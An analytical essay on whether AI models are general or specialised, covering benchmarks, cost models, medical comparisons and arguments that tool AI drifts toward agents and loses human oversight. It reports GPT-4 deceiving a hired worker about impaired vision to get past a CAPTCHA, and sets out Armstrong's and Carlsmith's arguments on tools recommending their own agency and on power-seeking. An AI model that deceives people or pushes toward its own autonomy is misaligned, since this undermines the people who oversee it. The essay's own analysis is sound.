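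Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent world in its own data. The first component captured about half the variation. A second, only borderline significant, was higher for models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude. Anthropic, Claude's developer, had concentrated on agentic coding, which did not automatically make Claude exceptional at mathematics.

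Krakauer also sees specialisation beneath the common factor. With the first component removed, the average correlation between benchmarks is −0.24, but this is weak evidence of specialisation. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must roughly cancel out, which gives an average correlation of around −0.25 in almost any data. Stronger evidence is that competition mathematics remains positively correlated with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming. Krakauer also found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from the year to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The second group contains four models, so the drop could easily be chance.

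Both explanations are probably partly right. Skills learned from predicting text transferred well enough for general models to beat many specialised systems, but developers also train models for particular skills. The balance between the two affects how general systems will develop. If breadth comes mainly from transfer, it takes little extra work. If it comes mainly from targeted training, developers can still build very broad models, but they have to fund each improvement, so progress depends on continued investment.

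### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Because of this agreement, Epoch combines a model's results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Averaging the scores would not work, because models take different tests and some tests are much harder. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope s for each benchmark, and chooses the values that best fit all the results together:

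expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above that difficulty should score about 73%, and a model 20 points above it should score about 88%. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both.

The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training improved by about 6. ProPakistani, a news site, reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 161, of the 198 models listed. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by 11 November, according to that week's *Epoch Brief* from Epoch AI.

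This is good evidence that the leading models are improving across many benchmarks, but the index can't test whether ability is general, because it assumes a single scale. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. The size of a gain is also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) compares the index to IQ, where the distance between two scores depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. A rise from 150 to 174 therefore doesn't mean a model has become 16% more intelligent.

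### Unfamiliar games and easy questions

The ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026 to test whether an AI can cope with something new. It puts an agent into simple turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal, so the agent has to discover both by playing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no instructions solved all 135 games.

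The score depends on efficiency. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed and squares the result, up to a maximum of 1. The person is the second best of ten first-time players. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%, so a system that completes levels slowly can still score very low.

In March every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* put GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September. In November the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

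All these results come from the foundation's standard setup, in which a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's models do much better with an adapter that preserves their reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% that way, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the surrounding software. That seems too harsh, because remembering one's own reasoning is different from receiving help with the game. In March, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 with hand-designed software scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

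ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also solved 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only repeat memorised answers. It doesn't settle Epoch AI's question, though, because developers may have trained their models on similar games after March, and the scores alone don't show whether the gains came from that training or from a wider improvement in learning.

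Other tests show where broad models remain weak. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Each group starts from one that at least one of five leading models had got wrong in four attempts.

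The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 86%. Part of that fall is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The fall still matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. Some smaller, faster models did far worse, and one scored only 19% on the consistency measure.

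About 73% of the wrong answers on Kelly and colleagues' test involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that people can easily answer. Kelly and colleagues built their test around questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, so it probably exaggerates how often a user would meet such failures. *HumanSightBench* avoids this problem because it chose questions that are easy for people, regardless of how models did on them. Both benchmarks show that a model can have very broad abilities and still lack a basic skill that nearly every sighted person has.

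### Whether "AGI" is empty, and whether broad systems exist

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, calls AGI an "unscientific myth" in *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025). As Neuroscience News explains in *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, he thinks the idea of AGI rests on three mistaken beliefs: that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general, that machines have desires of their own, and that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power. He sees AI as a collection of specific applications and wants the institutions that already oversee fields such as medicine and copyright to regulate it.

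The claim that "AGI" has no clear meaning is easy to confuse with the claim that there are no broad systems, only separate applications.

It is largely true that AGI has no single agreed meaning, and a system can meet one definition but not another. OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work. Ilić and Gignac discuss a proposal to use the term for positive correlations between abilities, which even weak models can show. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Brookings cites, thinks general intelligence requires sentience. EconoTimes, a news site, pointed out in October 2026 that Astra's game scores don't show whether it meets OpenAI's standard, and ARC Prize says that mastering its benchmark does not prove AGI.

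The term AGI can still be useful even though it has several meanings. Krakauer cites a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues to define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across the abilities that psychologists recognise. People can dispute the choice of abilities but still test a model against them. Mueller's objection to limitless generality does not apply to a definition like this, because no well-educated adult is limitlessly general.

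The claim that there are only separate applications is much weaker. Wang and colleagues list hiring, lending, children's stories, legal drafting and programming among the uses of general-purpose models, and one model can do all of these without any change to its weights. Mueller is describing the uses of AI, which are divided by field. Mueller's advice on regulation may still be sound. Wang and colleagues also recommend regulating uses and their effects, although they insist that general-purpose models differ in important ways from task-specific ones.

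Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also argued in a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that even human intelligence is specialised. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort those signals into two groups. A brain can learn only a vanishingly small share of these groupings.

The arithmetic is correct, and it shows that no physical system can be good at everything. But that limit applies to people, language models and chess programs alike, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

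LeCun's doubts about language are more specific. He and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote, "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence", and argued that AI should learn about the world directly. The visual failures in Humanity's First Exam fit this view quite well. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 fits it less well, since models that began with text prediction now do well in unfamiliar interactive games. Neither result is a clean test of their claim, because leading models no longer train on language alone.

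The Brookings article argued that training ever larger models on more data had "hit a wall", and cited a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Developers do now rely more on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but overall progress did not stall. Epoch AI's index rose from 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 147 for o3 in April 2025, three months before the article appeared, and the leading models have gained more than 20 points since. The surveyed researchers may still be right that full general intelligence needs new methods, but a system can be general-purpose and fall well short of that.

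Brookings also described GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 as narrow systems whose failures would stay within particular domains. This makes sense only if "narrow" means anything below human-level generality. One of Brookings's own examples makes GPT-4 hard to call narrow. Researchers asked it to hire a person to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out software. GPT-4 told the worker that it had impaired vision, a deception nobody had suggested.

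## What one general model costs against many specialised ones

GPT-4 can do many jobs, but it may not be the cheapest way to do any one of them. If dedicated tools were always cheaper, companies would need an unusual reason to build a general model. Simple arithmetic shows when dedicated tools are likely to be cheaper.

### The cost of building

Suppose a company wants to automate N tasks. If it builds a dedicated tool for each one from scratch, at a cost of C per tool, it pays N × C. It could instead train one general model for F and adapt the model to each task for c, which comes to F + N × c. Adaptation saves C − c on every task, so the general route is cheaper once those savings add up to more than F:

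N > F / (C − c)

A translator, a contract reader and a customer-service tool all need a good command of English, so a company that builds each from scratch pays for that three times. Fine-tuning one large language model for all three jobs avoids the repeated cost. Drexler's 2019 report on AI services appeared just as developers were starting to fine-tune such models, and one later criticism is that it overlooked this saving.

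In one hypothetical example, F is $999 billion, C is $1 trillion and c is $1 billion. The table compares the totals with those for a much cheaper dedicated tool.

| Tasks | Dedicated tools at $1 trillion each | Dedicated tools at $50 billion each | One general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $500 billion | $1.009 trillion |
| 21 | $21 trillion | $1.05 trillion | $1.02 trillion |

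With the original figures, the two routes cost the same for one task, and the general model costs about a tenth as much for ten. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that one dedicated tool costs as much as a general model. The general model becomes cheaper at 21 tasks if each tool costs $50 billion, and at a thousand if each costs $2 billion.

In practice, C varies enormously. A loan-scoring model needs a table of past applications and no English, so it is cheap to build, and software that automates model-building makes it cheaper still. A tool that drafts contracts costs more because it has to learn much of what a general model learns.

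F is also less fixed than the formula suggests. When developers have to train a general model for particular skills, each added skill raises F, so part of F is a cost per task.

The two routes also differ in timing. A company that builds separate tools can automate its most profitable task first and stop there. A company that builds a general system must spend F before it can automate any task, but each further task then costs little to add, so many jobs could become automatable at around the same time. That would be close to the "lumpy" kind of advance that Hanson thought rare.

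### Running costs and distillation

Once somebody has trained a general model, F is already spent, and a buyer with a new task only has to compare C with c. A dedicated tool can still win if it is cheaper to run. If each use costs g on the general model and s on the special one, building from scratch pays only when the number of uses exceeds:

(C − c) / (g − s)

Suppose a specialised tool costs $10 million to build from scratch, while adapting a general model costs $1 million. The general model costs 1 cent per use and the tool 0.1 cents. Each use of the tool saves 0.9 cents, so it takes a billion uses to recover the extra $9 million. A company that screens card payments could reach that number, but a single hospital sorting patient requests probably never would.

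A large model can realistically cost ten times as much to run as a small one. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from a research group at the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the cost of serving a model with 7 billion parameters at 10 to 30 times less than that of one with 70 to 175 billion.

Distillation gives buyers a third option, a small model trained to imitate a large one on a limited range of tasks. The large model does the task many times, and developers train the small model to reproduce its answers, so people don't have to write the labels. The Nvidia paper gives 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb for fine-tuning a small model. The small model has usually had some general pre-training, so it doesn't have to learn the language from scratch.

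If distillation cost $1.9 million in the example above, it would cost only $0.9 million more than simple adaptation, and the small model would pay for itself after 100 million uses instead of a billion. So distillation makes specialised models more common, but those models are made from general ones, which means they may inherit the general models' flaws and are cheap only because somebody has paid F.

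### Small models inside agents

Agents could use many such models, because an agent calls a language model repeatedly, often for small tasks such as choosing a tool or filling in a form. The Nvidia paper argues that developers now write elaborate prompts to restrict a large general model to a narrow task, when a small model fine-tuned for that task would do. A small model trained on a single output format may also be less likely to return something the surrounding program can't read.

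Developers can record the calls the agent makes during its ordinary work, remove private information, group similar requests and fine-tune a small model on each group. The large model then handles only what is left, such as planning or recovering from an unfamiliar error. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends the same arrangement, with small models as the default and large ones as a fallback.

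The Nvidia paper estimates that small models could reliably take over about 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT (which imitates a software company), 40% in Open Operator (which automates workflows) and 70% in Cradle (which operates programs by looking at the screen). These figures are judgements based on how each agent works, and the paper doesn't report testing them by replacing the models and measuring the results.

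The paper also concedes a good economic objection to specialised models. A provider can keep a general model busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a specialised model may sit idle for much of the day. A small model that is 20 times cheaper at full load loses its cost advantage if it is busy only 5% of the time and the general model is always busy. An agent's developer may also have to hire people to run the small models. The paper expects better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help, but says "the jury is still out".

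### Finance and mathematics

The cost formulas assume that both kinds of model do the job equally well. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of that assumption. It compared GPT-4's scores with those of small models trained for each task and with the published scores of BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of financial and general text. GPT-4 received instructions and sometimes a few examples, but no further training.

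| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in financial news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial figures | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT on three of the four tasks, by a wide margin on the one that needed the most reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may explain this, so the result doesn't show that financial training was useless. The small models were easily the best on two of the tasks, but they could be fragile. The name-finder scored 82.7 after training on data that resembled the test, but only 17.2 after training on more general text.

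The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, seems to show a similar shift from specialised to general systems. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's problems: AlphaProof, which searches for formal proofs, and AlphaGeometry 2, which solves geometry problems. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

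A year later, a version of the general model Gemini solved five problems and scored 35. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) announced perfect scores. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) adds that an investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to four other leading models and all of them got full marks, compared with only seven of the 666 human contestants.

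The contrast between 2024 and 2025 is only partial. The specialised systems of 2024 already relied on Gemini, a general model that Google DeepMind had fine-tuned to translate about a million problems into formal language for AlphaProof's training. The general model of 2025 had extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions to consult, and hints on how to approach olympiad problems. In the cost model's terms, DeepMind replaced a large C with a c that was still substantial.

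### Medicine

Medicine has the most recent comparisons, and their results conflict. When models were small, pre-training on medical text gave them an advantage, as *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) recounts. Larger general models with no medical training then reached or came close to the pass mark in the US medical licensing exam. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, found most medical models behind their general counterparts, partly because developers had built them on general models that were by then out of date, and partly because their medical training came mainly from journal articles rather than patient records.

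*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, that compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two commercial products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on 500 benchmark questions, which a panel of AI models graded, and on 100 questions from practising doctors, where three physicians graded each answer.

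Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They showed 149 physicians pairs of anonymous answers to 620 real questions in the physicians' own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won roughly as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate. Physicians tended to prefer longer answers, which may have hurt GPT-5.5, whose answers were usually the shorter in the pair. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

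Each study took its questions from users of the kind of system that won. The NYU questions came from staff using their organisation's version of ChatGPT, and Feng and colleagues' came from OpenEvidence's users. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, and only about 1% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed it. The company accuses the NYU researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, which Oermann denies. OpenEvidence still led when Feng and colleagues used questions from an outside benchmark, but by 14 points instead of 25. They credit OpenEvidence's success to engineering for a particular group of users, and say that better prompts might have improved the general models.

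Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten systems on 1,536 questions written by Chinese physicians. The two medical systems scored highest, Baichuan-M4 with 0.563 and OpenEvidence with 0.449, but the general model Kimi-K3 nearly matched OpenEvidence with 0.446. All ten recalled the treatment guidelines almost perfectly but differed in how well they applied them to patients. The ranking also changed with the task. OpenEvidence came first at interpreting real laboratory reports but seventh on cases that stated the question outright. Zhao and colleagues warn against generalising about medical systems from only two.

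Specialised models have a clearer advantage in images. Google made MedGemma, a family of open-weight models that anyone can download and alter, by training its general Gemma 3 models further on medical text and images. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) compared MedGemma with Gemma 3 and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model.

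| Test | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a dataset not used in training | 49.9 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| Tissue slides | 71.6 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| Retina photographs | 75.3 | 20.3 | 27.7 |
| Skin conditions | 71.7 | 66.9 | 81.0 |
| Medical exam questions | 86.2 | 74.9 | 93.9 |
| Harder expert-level questions | 25.7 | 15.7 | 43.1 |

The last two rows are for a text-only version of MedGemma. MedGemma improved on its parent in every row, but the larger general model was still better at text and at skin conditions. The gaps for tissue and retina images probably overstate MedGemma's advantage, because Google had trained it on other images from the same collections. *PsychiatryBench* found similarly mixed results. MedGemma nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro overall, scoring 78.5% against 80.2%, and beat almost every general model at classifying specific disorders,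 but it was weaker than the best of them at planning treatment.

Narrow models also do well at predictions about a hospital's own patients. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) compared how well models could predict from medical records who would die in hospital, stay more than a week or return within 30 days. General language models without extra training did far worse than every model trained on such records, and worse still when asked to reason step by step. A single model trained for all three predictions scored only slightly below separate models for each. *MedJev* (2026) found that a language model could predict deaths well without training on the hospital's outcomes, but that models trained on those outcomes were better at predicting outcomes that depend on how a particular hospital operates.

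*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which Oermann also co-authored, is consistent with his later study. Answering a doctor's question draws on published knowledge, while forecasting a hospital's readmissions depends on local records that no general model has seen.

Access to a hospital's own data may matter more than specialisation itself. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* compared three models at sorting patients' online requests. The best one had only 0.1 billion parameters but was trained on the hospital's own data. It beat both a general model with 7 billion parameters and HuatuoGPT-II, a medical model that was not trained on that hospital's requests. The comparison was uneven, as its researchers acknowledge, and fine-tuning the larger models on the same data might have closed the gap.

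None of these studies shows that patients do better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, thinks there is too little evidence that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

### When each route pays

Outside medicine, dedicated tools have the best prospects where a task needs little general knowledge and has plentiful data of its own. Chess is an extreme case. AlphaZero, the method later used in AlphaProof, learned chess by playing against itself, so nobody had to collect examples. Strong chess programs also already exist, so for anyone who uses one, C, like F, has already been spent. The same is true for anyone who uses AlphaFold to predict protein structures. Weather forecasting relies more on physical measurements than on text, and forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day, which helps to justify a dedicated model even if training it takes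 a lot of computation.

A general model is cheaper for the many jobs that require language and common knowledge but come up too rarely to justify a dedicated tool. A small firm might want a lease summarised one day and a spreadsheet repaired the next, and a tool built for either job would never save enough to cover its cost. General models also suit jobs that keep changing, because writing a new prompt costs much less than building a new model.

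A large business with a stable, frequent task will often do best with a small model that it has distilled or fine-tuned from a general one. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that competition works against models that cost too much for the job, but the specialised product it favours here is made from a general model.

This affects how many firms can compete at each stage. If F is very large, only a few firms can afford to train a leading general model, and a firm that spends far less may attract hardly any customers. Adapting an existing model costs much less, so thousands of firms can sell specialised versions. The products on sale could then fit Drexler's picture of many separate services, even though most of them depend on models from a handful of suppliers.

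The number of suppliers need not fall to one. In 2026, models from at least five companies in the United States and China got perfect olympiad scores. Distillation also makes it harder for a leader to stay ahead, because a rival that can collect answers from the leader's model gets some of the benefit of F without paying for it. But general models improve so quickly that specialised ones soon fall behind unless their makers move to a newer base model, as *BRIDGE* found in medicine. Sellers of specialised tools therefore give developers of general models a steady market and a commercial reason to keep training new ones.

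## Why tools are turned into agents, and proposals to stop short of that

A company that has a general model, or a small one distilled from it, still has to decide whether the system should act or only advise. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that advice would be enough. He called software that only advises "tool AI", and his main example was Google Maps.

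Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the driver the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) quotes a passage in which Karnofsky argued that tools and agents differ in a single step. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then displays that action with its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate these steps in nearly all modern software. He saw no reason to expect a tool to trick its user, because it has no instruction to bring anything about. He also thought the tool should be our default picture of how AGI will work.

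The two steps are harder to separate in a modern coding agent. It edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, so it has to act to find out which action is best. Without permission to run programs, it would also give worse advice. Gwern, an independent writer, made a general version of this objection and a simpler one about speed.

### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

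The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Suppose a person accounts for a share h of the time each decision takes, and the software that does the rest becomes s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a person accounts for half the time a task takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the pace. Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading firm, which could not survive with that delay.

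The pressure to remove the person also grows as the software improves. If a decision needs five minutes of computing and five minutes of human review, removing the reviewer makes it twice as fast. If the software becomes ten times faster, the decision takes five and a half minutes with the reviewer and half a minute without, so removing the reviewer makes it 11 times as fast. For that gain, a firm might accept software that is somewhat worse than the reviewer at spotting mistakes.

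Eventually the person overseeing a tool may add nothing. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that the software suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. Gwern also points to the US Air Force, which struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that operational pressure was leading the pilots to give approval without scrutiny.

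How much this matters depends on h, which varies widely between jobs. A drug takes years to test, so a week of human review barely delays it. Amdahl's law also concerns the time one decision takes, so a firm that cares more about total output can hire more reviewers or ask each to check a sample. Chess is an unusually good case for removing people, because the computer has full information about the board and a mistake loses only a game. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to continue because customers want results, such as reaching a destination, and advice such as directions is only a means to them.

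### Choosing what to look at, compute and try

Gwern's second argument applies even when people only want answers from a system. A system can usually answer better if it can choose how to work. It might concentrate on the unclear part of an image, spend longer on a hard question, or look something up. During training, it can pick the examples it would learn most from. In research, it can use the results of one experiment to choose the next.

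A drug comparison shows where the gain comes from. Suppose researchers can make 100 measurements, and patients' responses to drug B vary three times as much as their responses to drug A. Taking 50 measurements of each would waste some on A, whose average is easier to estimate. With 25 for A and 75 for B, they can estimate the difference between the drugs as precisely as with 125 split evenly. But they may not know at the start which drug is more variable, in which case they need to adjust the split as results come in.

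Google Maps has a version of the same problem. So many drivers follow its directions that the directions change the traffic, and routes that suit each driver can make an area more congested for everyone. A system that modelled its own effects, or also controlled the traffic lights, could do better.

The actions in these examples differ widely in how much they affect the outside world. A model that chooses which part of an image to examine has no outside effect, and Karnofsky's user still makes every decision that matters. Looking up a web page has a small effect, and ordering a laboratory experiment has a larger one. Gwern makes a strong case for letting a system direct its own reading and reasoning, but a developer can do that without also letting it spend money.

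Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to answer questions and do nothing else. It can do other things too, so its options A include all the tool's options T. The best option in a larger set can't be worse than the best in a smaller one:

best result from A ≥ best result from T

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best behaviour available to each system, and training may not find that behaviour. Gwern partly addresses this by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn where acting doesn't help, and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. The proof also leaves out the harm done by mistakes. An assistant that can send emails could match one that only drafts them by never sending anything, but if it sometimes sends a confidential file to the wrong customer,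 the firm would have been better off with drafts. Gwern acknowledges that, because the two results can be equal, someone can accept the proof and still think that tools answer questions as well as agents do.

### When the best plan is an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a tool AI might recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose somebody asks it for the best plan to reach a goal, using only the resources they control, such as money, energy and influence. The AI is also one of those resources, and it may be better at the job than any of the others. For almost any goal, the best plan would therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the AI, the better this plan becomes. The recommendation could also be less obvious, since a complicated plan might turn the AI into an agent as a side effect, or might lead people to consult the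 tool constantly and always follow its advice.

A commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task "and stop" would not create an agent, because the agent would carry on. The reply was that stopping applies to the program's own calculation. A tool can stop as instructed after suggesting a plan that turns it into an agent. This problem resembles Wei Dai's worry about Drexler's bounded planning service.

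Armstrong's argument assumes only that the tool's search counts the tool itself among the available resources, not that the tool has desires. Google Maps does not count itself as a resource, and the discussion under the post left open how far the example applies to real systems. A person would also have to accept the tool's plan, and Karnofsky's design lets them refuse it. But developers already connect models to web browsers and payment systems without a tool suggesting it, so ordinary commercial reasons seem to be enough to turn tools into agents.

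### Carlsmith's three reasons

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the most careful estimate of these incentives. It considers systems with three properties: they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans using a model of the world; and that model is broad enough to represent what would happen if they gained or lost power over people. DeepMind's AlphaGo plans, but it lacks the third property because its model covers only the Go board.

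Among the reasons for building agents, Carlsmith gives most weight to their usefulness. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning an election all involve choosing actions for their likely results, often in unfamiliar conditions with little room for trial and error. A system that can't do this will leave much of the work to people.

The available techniques may also favor agents. Many useful tasks have little training data, so the cheapest way to automate them may be to train one broad planner that learns new tasks quickly. Carlsmith compares this to a market for tables in which flammable wood is the cheapest material. Manufacturers have an incentive to use it even though customers would happily buy fire-resistant tables. Training on internet text also makes it hard to keep a model from learning about its own situation.

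Planning could also appear as a by-product of training. A system trained only to predict text might come to plan internally because planning improves its predictions, and the developer might not be able to detect this.

Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070 and, if they were, an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them. The chance of both is therefore 52%. The 65% estimate looks low now that coding agents plan over many steps and leading models can do original mathematics.

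The remaining 20% reflects doubt about how useful planners will be. Carlsmith points out that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. Self-driving cars of the time had little broad understanding of what was going on around them, though one might have expected them to need it. Perhaps collections of specialised systems will do most of the work, as Drexler expected. Carlsmith would be substantially comforted to learn that planners were not uniquely useful.

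But dividing up the work does not necessarily avoid planning. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's job with several systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks. Together the systems plan for profit, even though none of them pursues it by itself.

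Drexler replies that agentic workflows can stay bounded, a view that follows from his wider model of AI services. Carlsmith notes that many of Drexler's arguments address agents that improve themselves or pursue unlimited goals, which Carlsmith's definition does not require. Under that definition, a system that works on one task and then stops can still count as a planner, so they could both be right about the same product. They disagree more about whether people will stay involved. Carlsmith thinks human checks could well be useful, but expects pressure to remove them as AI gets faster. This is Gwern's argument about speed again, and the limits on a workflow will last only as long as its owner is willing to accept slower work.

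### How much autonomy companies grant

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. In October, Decrypt reported that AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

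The two figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic estimated who led the work, and a person could still have been involved in work that Claude led. Google DeepMind counted changes that needed any human contribution, and AI completed the remaining 12% or so alone. Anthropic's figure is evidence that companies can delegate much more within a few months once models are good enough. DeepMind's shows that AI can do most of the writing while people are still involved in most of the changes.

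Google DeepMind also reported no significant acceleration in its overall AI progress. Under Amdahl's law, something like this would be expected if people's time had become the limit, but a shortage of chips could have the same effect. Both companies develop AI and have staff who can check its code, so these figures are probably weak evidence of how much autonomy a hospital or a bank would allow.

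### Aguirre's limit on the combination

Aguirre accepts most of this account of the incentives and concludes that governments have to change them. His plan would prevent any one system from combining autonomy, generality and high capability. He calls any system that doesn't combine all three "Tool AI", a broader category than Karnofsky's because it includes some systems that act.

The plan relies first on liability. A developer normally has to pay for harm only if somebody can show it was at fault. Aguirre would apply strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to systems with all three properties. Every company involved in making such a system would share responsibility, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could avoid these rules by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it is reliably safe and controllable.

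| System | Properties | Treatment under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Autonomous and capable, but narrow | Existing regulation, with no added liability |
| Limited personal assistant | General and autonomous, but not highly capable | Lower liability |
| Expert system that only answers questions | General and capable, but passive | Lower liability |
| Full AGI | All three | Strict liability, and a licence that requires proof of safety |

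Liability rules could take effect quickly because they don't need detailed technical standards. Licensing would follow, with requirements that rise with capability. For the most capable systems, developers would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety and control before they started building. Judges could also order a company to stop.

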